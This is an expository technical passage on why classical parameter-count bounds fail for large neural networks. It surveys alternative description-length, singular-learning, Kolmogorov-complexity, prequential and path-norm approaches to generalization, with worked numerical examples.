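A network with 3,072 inputs, enough for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and one hidden layer of 3,250 units has about 10 million parameters. If we fit it to 50,000 examples, the number of parameters times log n / n is

10,000,000 × 10.82 / 50,000 = 2,164.

When the responses lie in an interval of length 1, a constant function guarantees a risk of at most 0.25, so this bound is useless. Yet Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that networks with more parameters than data often predict new data surprisingly well, even when trained without a complexity penalty.

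The codelength theorem still holds for these networks, because describing the parameters one by one is only one way to choose the codelengths. However, the penalty term 5.25L/n for bounded responses falls below 0.25 only when the description length L is below 2,400 nats, or about 0.0002 nats per parameter. A useful code therefore has to exploit some regularity in the weights.

For example, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a language model with 335 million parameters that achieved about 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning when only 200 numbers were adjusted. These numbers are coordinates in a subspace of the parameter space. If the statistician fixes the original model and the subspace before seeing the new data, the description only has to specify the coordinates. With 50,000 examples and log n nats per coordinate, they add 0.04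 per example to the simplified bound.

A valid bound can therefore be uninformative, and a complexity measure can correlate with test error across many networks without giving a valid bound for any of them.

### A code that does not depend on width

Takeishi and Takeuchi construct a short code for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and internal weights drawn at random and then fixed. The statistician estimates only the m outer weights, so the problem is linear regression with m features. The squares of the outer weights sum to at most 1. The inputs are d independent standard normal variables, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Putting a grid over all m weights would give a bound of order m log n / n.

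When m is much larger than d, the outputs of the hidden units are highly correlated. Let J be the matrix of their average products. Moving the outer weights a distance t along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue μ changes the function by a squared distance of μt². If μ is tiny, the function barely changes, so the movement can be left out of the code. Takeishi and Takeuchi show that just d(d + 3)/2 directions account for about 97.7 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues. The table gives their approximate eigenvalues and the functions they represent in a very wide network.

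| Number of directions | Eigenvalue | Value for d = 10 | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2d + 1)/(4π) | 1.67 | Multiples of the length of x |
| d | 1/4 | 0.25 | Linear functions of x |
| d(d + 1)/2 − 1 | 1/(2π(d + 2)) | 0.013 | Quadratic functions of x, divided by its length |

The code uses a grid along these directions only, with spacing proportional to 1/√(nμ), and sets the other coordinates to zero. If the penalty is α times the codelength, the leading term of the risk bound is

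α d(d + 3) log n / (4n).

With ten inputs, 50,000 examples, α = 2 and σ² = 1, describing the 65 coordinates adds about 0.010 to the bound, including lower-order terms. A grid over a million outer weights would add about 216.

The omitted directions add another term, about 0.023d/σ², or 0.23 in this example. This term does not shrink as n grows, because the code never describes those directions. The proof obtains it by adding up all the omitted eigenvalues. If the code used the exact eigenvectors, the proof would need only the largest omitted eigenvalue, because the squared outer weights sum to at most 1. The true remainder may therefore be much smaller.

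The theorem also requires the approximate eigenvectors to be nearly orthogonal. For random internal weights, the proof guarantees this with high probability only if the width m is very large. With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, m must be much larger than 10^14. But for a particular network, the statistician can check the condition from a 65 × 65 matrix of inner products.

Because the internal weights are fixed, Barron's lower bound for fixed bases applies. If the target is outside the model, the risk bound increases by the target's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best network in the model. Takeishi and Takeuchi see a possible link between their code and gradient descent, which learns the directions with large eigenvalues first. Stopping it early would leave the other directions mostly unused, as their code does.

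### The volume of near-optimal weights

When all the weights can change, many weight vectors may give almost the same function. Singular learning theory measures this redundancy by the volume V(ε) of the set of weight vectors whose distributions are within Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the true one. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

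In a regular model with p parameters, the region is a small ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(p/2), so λ = p/2. Redundancy makes λ smaller. Suppose the model is a single sigmoid unit with ten inputs and bounded weights, and the target is zero. The unit fits the target with any internal weights and shift, as long as the outer weight is close to zero. The volume is then proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, although the unit has 12 parameters. With 10,000 examples, λ log n is 4.6 nats, compared with 55 nats for a regular model with 12 parameters.

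Urdshals and colleagues use these volumes to construct a two-part code. They cover the model with a finite set of distributions and give each one a codelength equal to the logarithm of

total volume of weights / volume of weights within ε of that distribution.

A distribution that many weight vectors can produce therefore has a short description. With ε of order 1/n, the redundancy of the code is

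λ log n − (r − 1) log log n + O(1),

where the whole number r, known as the multiplicity, comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume. Through Li's theorem, doubling the codelengths gives a risk bound of 2λ log n / n plus lower-order terms.

The proof assumes independent examples, a true distribution that belongs to the model, and a finite set of outcomes whose probabilities stay above a fixed minimum. It also assumes that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, which excludes ReLU units. The O(1) term stays bounded as n grows, but the theorem does not limit its size for a network with billions of weights.

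If a network with 10 million weights had λ = 500, λ log n / n would be 0.11 for 50,000 examples. But there is no reliable way to compute λ for a large network. Urdshals and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones. They note that the theory behind the sampler does not cover all neural networks, and that the estimates change with a temperature setting that should not matter. They also consider it unrealistic that the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters.

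Their experiments compare these estimates with how far the models can be compressed. They took checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a larger estimated λ needed more levels. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98.

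The experiments support the direction of the relationship, but not the size the theory predicts. A heuristic argument in the same work gives a required precision of (λ/p) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where ε is the tolerated increase in loss. For the largest model this is about one ten-millionth of a bit, while even a two-level grid takes one bit per weight.

Training time is another possible explanation, because the estimated λ rises during training in most of the models, and plotting the required number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. The results for other forms of compression were less regular. For instance, when Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the relationship flattened late in the training of the largest model.

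### Codes for transformers

A code can also exploit patterns in the weights that have nothing to do with volume. The most general measure of such patterns is Kolmogorov complexity. For a function f, this is the length K(f), in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. With inputs X and labels Y, the corresponding ideal two-part codelength is

min_f { K(f) − log₂ p_f(Y | X) }.

No algorithm can compute this minimum in general, because no algorithm can decide which programs stop. It becomes computable if we consider only programs that run within given limits on time and memory.

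Shaw and colleagues call a family of codes for transformers asymptotically optimal if, at every such limit, its shortest codelength exceeds the ideal for that limit by at most a constant, which must be the same for all datasets and limits. The shortest codelength therefore eventually comes within a constant of the ideal as the transformer gets more layers and a longer context.

The proof that such codes exist uses transformer weights constructed to simulate a Turing machine. Extra tokens before the input store the program, and the code length of the weights equals the length of the program. A second construction suits gradient-based training. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and uses a Gaussian mixture prior, shared across groups of weights. The description is short when the weights cluster around a few values. Sharing weights between layers also matters, because otherwise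 the description would grow with the number of layers.

Asymptotic optimality does not guarantee a short description of any particular dataset. Sending 50,000 yes-or-no labels directly takes 50,000 bits, so a guarantee with an additive constant of 100,000 bits would be useless for them. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the constant becomes negligible only as the data become more complex.

They tested the trainable code on parity, the task of deciding whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones. Some transformers started from random weights, and one started from weights that Shaw and colleagues had constructed to solve the task.

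| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of weights, bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maximum likelihood | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Codelength | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Codelength | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The constructed solution has a description about 3,000 times shorter, so it scores far better on the objective, but training from random weights did not find it. In a simpler experiment with a two-layer network, the mixture prior collapsed to a single peak and could no longer give clustered weights short descriptions. As in the previous section, the guarantee for a trained network depends on the solution that training finds.

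The risk theorems concern new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so they also do not cover accuracy on longer strings. In this experiment, the network with the short description did better on longer strings, but a small codelength does not guarantee that.

### Prequential regret

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a predictive code, which needs no description of the weights, to measure the complexity of a trained classifier. They divide the training set into consecutive blocks and train a network on the first t blocks, for each t in turn. Each network then encodes the labels in the next block. If Q_t is the predictive distribution after t blocks, the total codelength is

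L_preq = Σ_t Σ_{i in block t+1} log(1/Q_t(Y_i | X_i)).

After the last block, they train a final network on all the data. Its total training loss is the codelength of the same labels under this network, and the prequential regret is L_preq minus that codelength.

A receiver who knows the inputs and the training procedure can repeat every step, and so ends up with the final network as well as the labels. This suggests that the regret includes the cost of describing the network. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this claim under one condition. Let θ be the final weights, and let T(Y | X, θ) be the probability of the training labels given the inputs and those weights, when the data and the training procedure are both random. The condition is

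Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

For deterministic training, the expected regret is then at least the entropy of the weights given the inputs. When training is random, the lower bound is instead the mutual information between the weights and the labels given the inputs.

Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network nearly interpolates (gives almost every training label a high probability) and many label sequences lead to the same weights. They cannot check the condition directly, and it is demanding because changing one label usually changes the final weights at least slightly. If every label sequence leads to different weights, the right-hand side is 1, and no network with a positive training loss satisfies the condition.

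The entropy in the conclusion is also an unusual measure of complexity, because it can be close to zero even when the network has memorised every label. If training is deterministic, the inputs and labels determine the weights, so the entropy of the weights given the inputs cannot exceed the entropy of the labels given the inputs. For images with unambiguous labels, this bound is close to zero.

The next theorem bounds test error in terms of the regret. It treats the training and test sets as a random split of one pool of examples. The proof uses a code that first specifies which examples are in the training set and then describes the weights. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, specifying the split takes about 27,000 nats.

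This term makes the bound uninformative for deterministic training, whatever the regret. Consider a classifier that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. A random division puts all 10,000 of its errors in the test set with a probability of about exp(−27,000). The theorem excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold smaller than exp(−27,000), so it never rules out a test error of 100 per cent. The version for random training is also uninformative. With no training errors, its upper limit on the error over the pooled examples is at least 42 per cent, but that error cannot exceed 17 per cent.

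The empirical correlations are much stronger. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They varied settings such as depth and weight decay and computed the correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training performance. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation was 0.92 for both log loss and classification error. Spearman's rank correlation was about 0.88 and Kendall's about 0.68. An estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training set had Pearson correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08.

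On CIFAR-100, the Pearson correlations were again above 0.9. Three networks that fitted the training data badly had negative regret, which cannot bound any description length.

These correlations can be explained without appealing to compression. Each network encodes a block of labels it was not trained on, so the block's codelength measures the network's loss on new data. The regret per example is therefore an average of such losses at increasing sample sizes, minus the final training loss. Under log loss, the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the same training loss. These experiments use 40 blocks of growing size, the last of which contains about 13 per cent of the data and is encoded by a network trained on the rest. The regret thus resembles an ordinary validation estimate, and we would expect it to correlate with the gap even if description length played no role. It is still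 a practical measure, because the final network can be trained on every example.

### Penalties on the size of the weights

Penalising the size of the weights avoids the need for a short code. For the network with 10 million parameters and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/2, Barron and Klusowski's bound based on path variation V is 0.020V at the observed inputs. This is below 0.25 if V is at most 12. But if the weights are random, with variance 1/d for the internal weights and 1/m for the outer weights, which is a common initialisation, V is about 2,000 and the bound is 40. The bound is informative only if the penalty or the training procedure keeps V small.

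Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, prove rates for least squares with a penalty proportional to the path norm,

Σ_k |c_k| (|a_k|₁ + |b_k|)^s.

The activation function is max(0, z)^s, so s = 1 is the ordinary ReLU. If the target has at least s + (d + 1)/2 bounded derivatives, the squared error is at most of order

n^(−(d+2s+1)/(2d+2s+1)) log n

with high probability. For ReLU units the exponent is (d + 3)/(2d + 3), the minimax exponent for bounded variation in a fixed dimension. The number of units must be at least of order n^(d/(2d+2s+1)), which is about 110 for ten inputs and 50,000 examples if the constant is 1. There is no upper limit on the width, so the network can have far more parameters than examples.

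With ten inputs and ReLU units, this result requires at least 6.5 derivatives. If the target has a smaller whole number α of derivatives, the rate is n^(−2α/(2α+d)) log n, which is the classical rate times log n. Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that no estimator can improve by more than a logarithmic factor on the first rate over the class with bounded path norm, or on the second over the smoothness class.

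The upper bounds allow noise that is independent of the inputs and sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The statistician has to clip the fit at a level above the largest absolute value of the target. The theorem also assumes an exact minimiser of the penalised criterion and leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no numerical guarantee for a particular network.

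For deeper networks, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* defines a norm one layer at a time. The first layer contains linear functions with bounded weights and shifts. Each later layer's unit ball consists of weighted sums of activated functions from the previous layer's unit ball, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and limits of these sums. For ReLU networks, this norm agrees with the path norm. To include activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the definition replaces φ(z) with the functions φ(sz)/s for all s > 0. A feature φ(sz) then has a norm of at most s, which is roughly its steepest slope.

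The space includes networks of infinite width, but when there are finitely many training examples, some network of bounded width minimises the training error plus a penalty on the norm.

A product of layer norms is easier to compute than the smallest path norm of a function. For a ReLU network without shifts, this product is the total absolute outer weight times the largest row sum of absolute weights from each hidden layer. It is at least as large as the path norm, so a risk bound based on the path norm remains valid with the product in its place, though it may be much looser. If ten hidden layers have row sums of at most 2 and the total outer weight is 1, the product can be 1,024 even when the important paths have small weights.

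A network with a short description can also have a very large norm. With one input, a ReLU network with ten hidden layers of two units each can produce a sawtooth on [0, 1] with 1,024 straight pieces, whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. The network has about 60 parameters, so even a parameter-by-parameter description is short. But the sizes of the sawtooth's slope changes add up to about 2.1 million, and a network with one hidden layer needs a norm at least that large to represent it. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that, for functions of one input, depth can reduce this norm by at most a fixed factor. The norm penalty for the sawtooth is therefore very large even when the network is deep.
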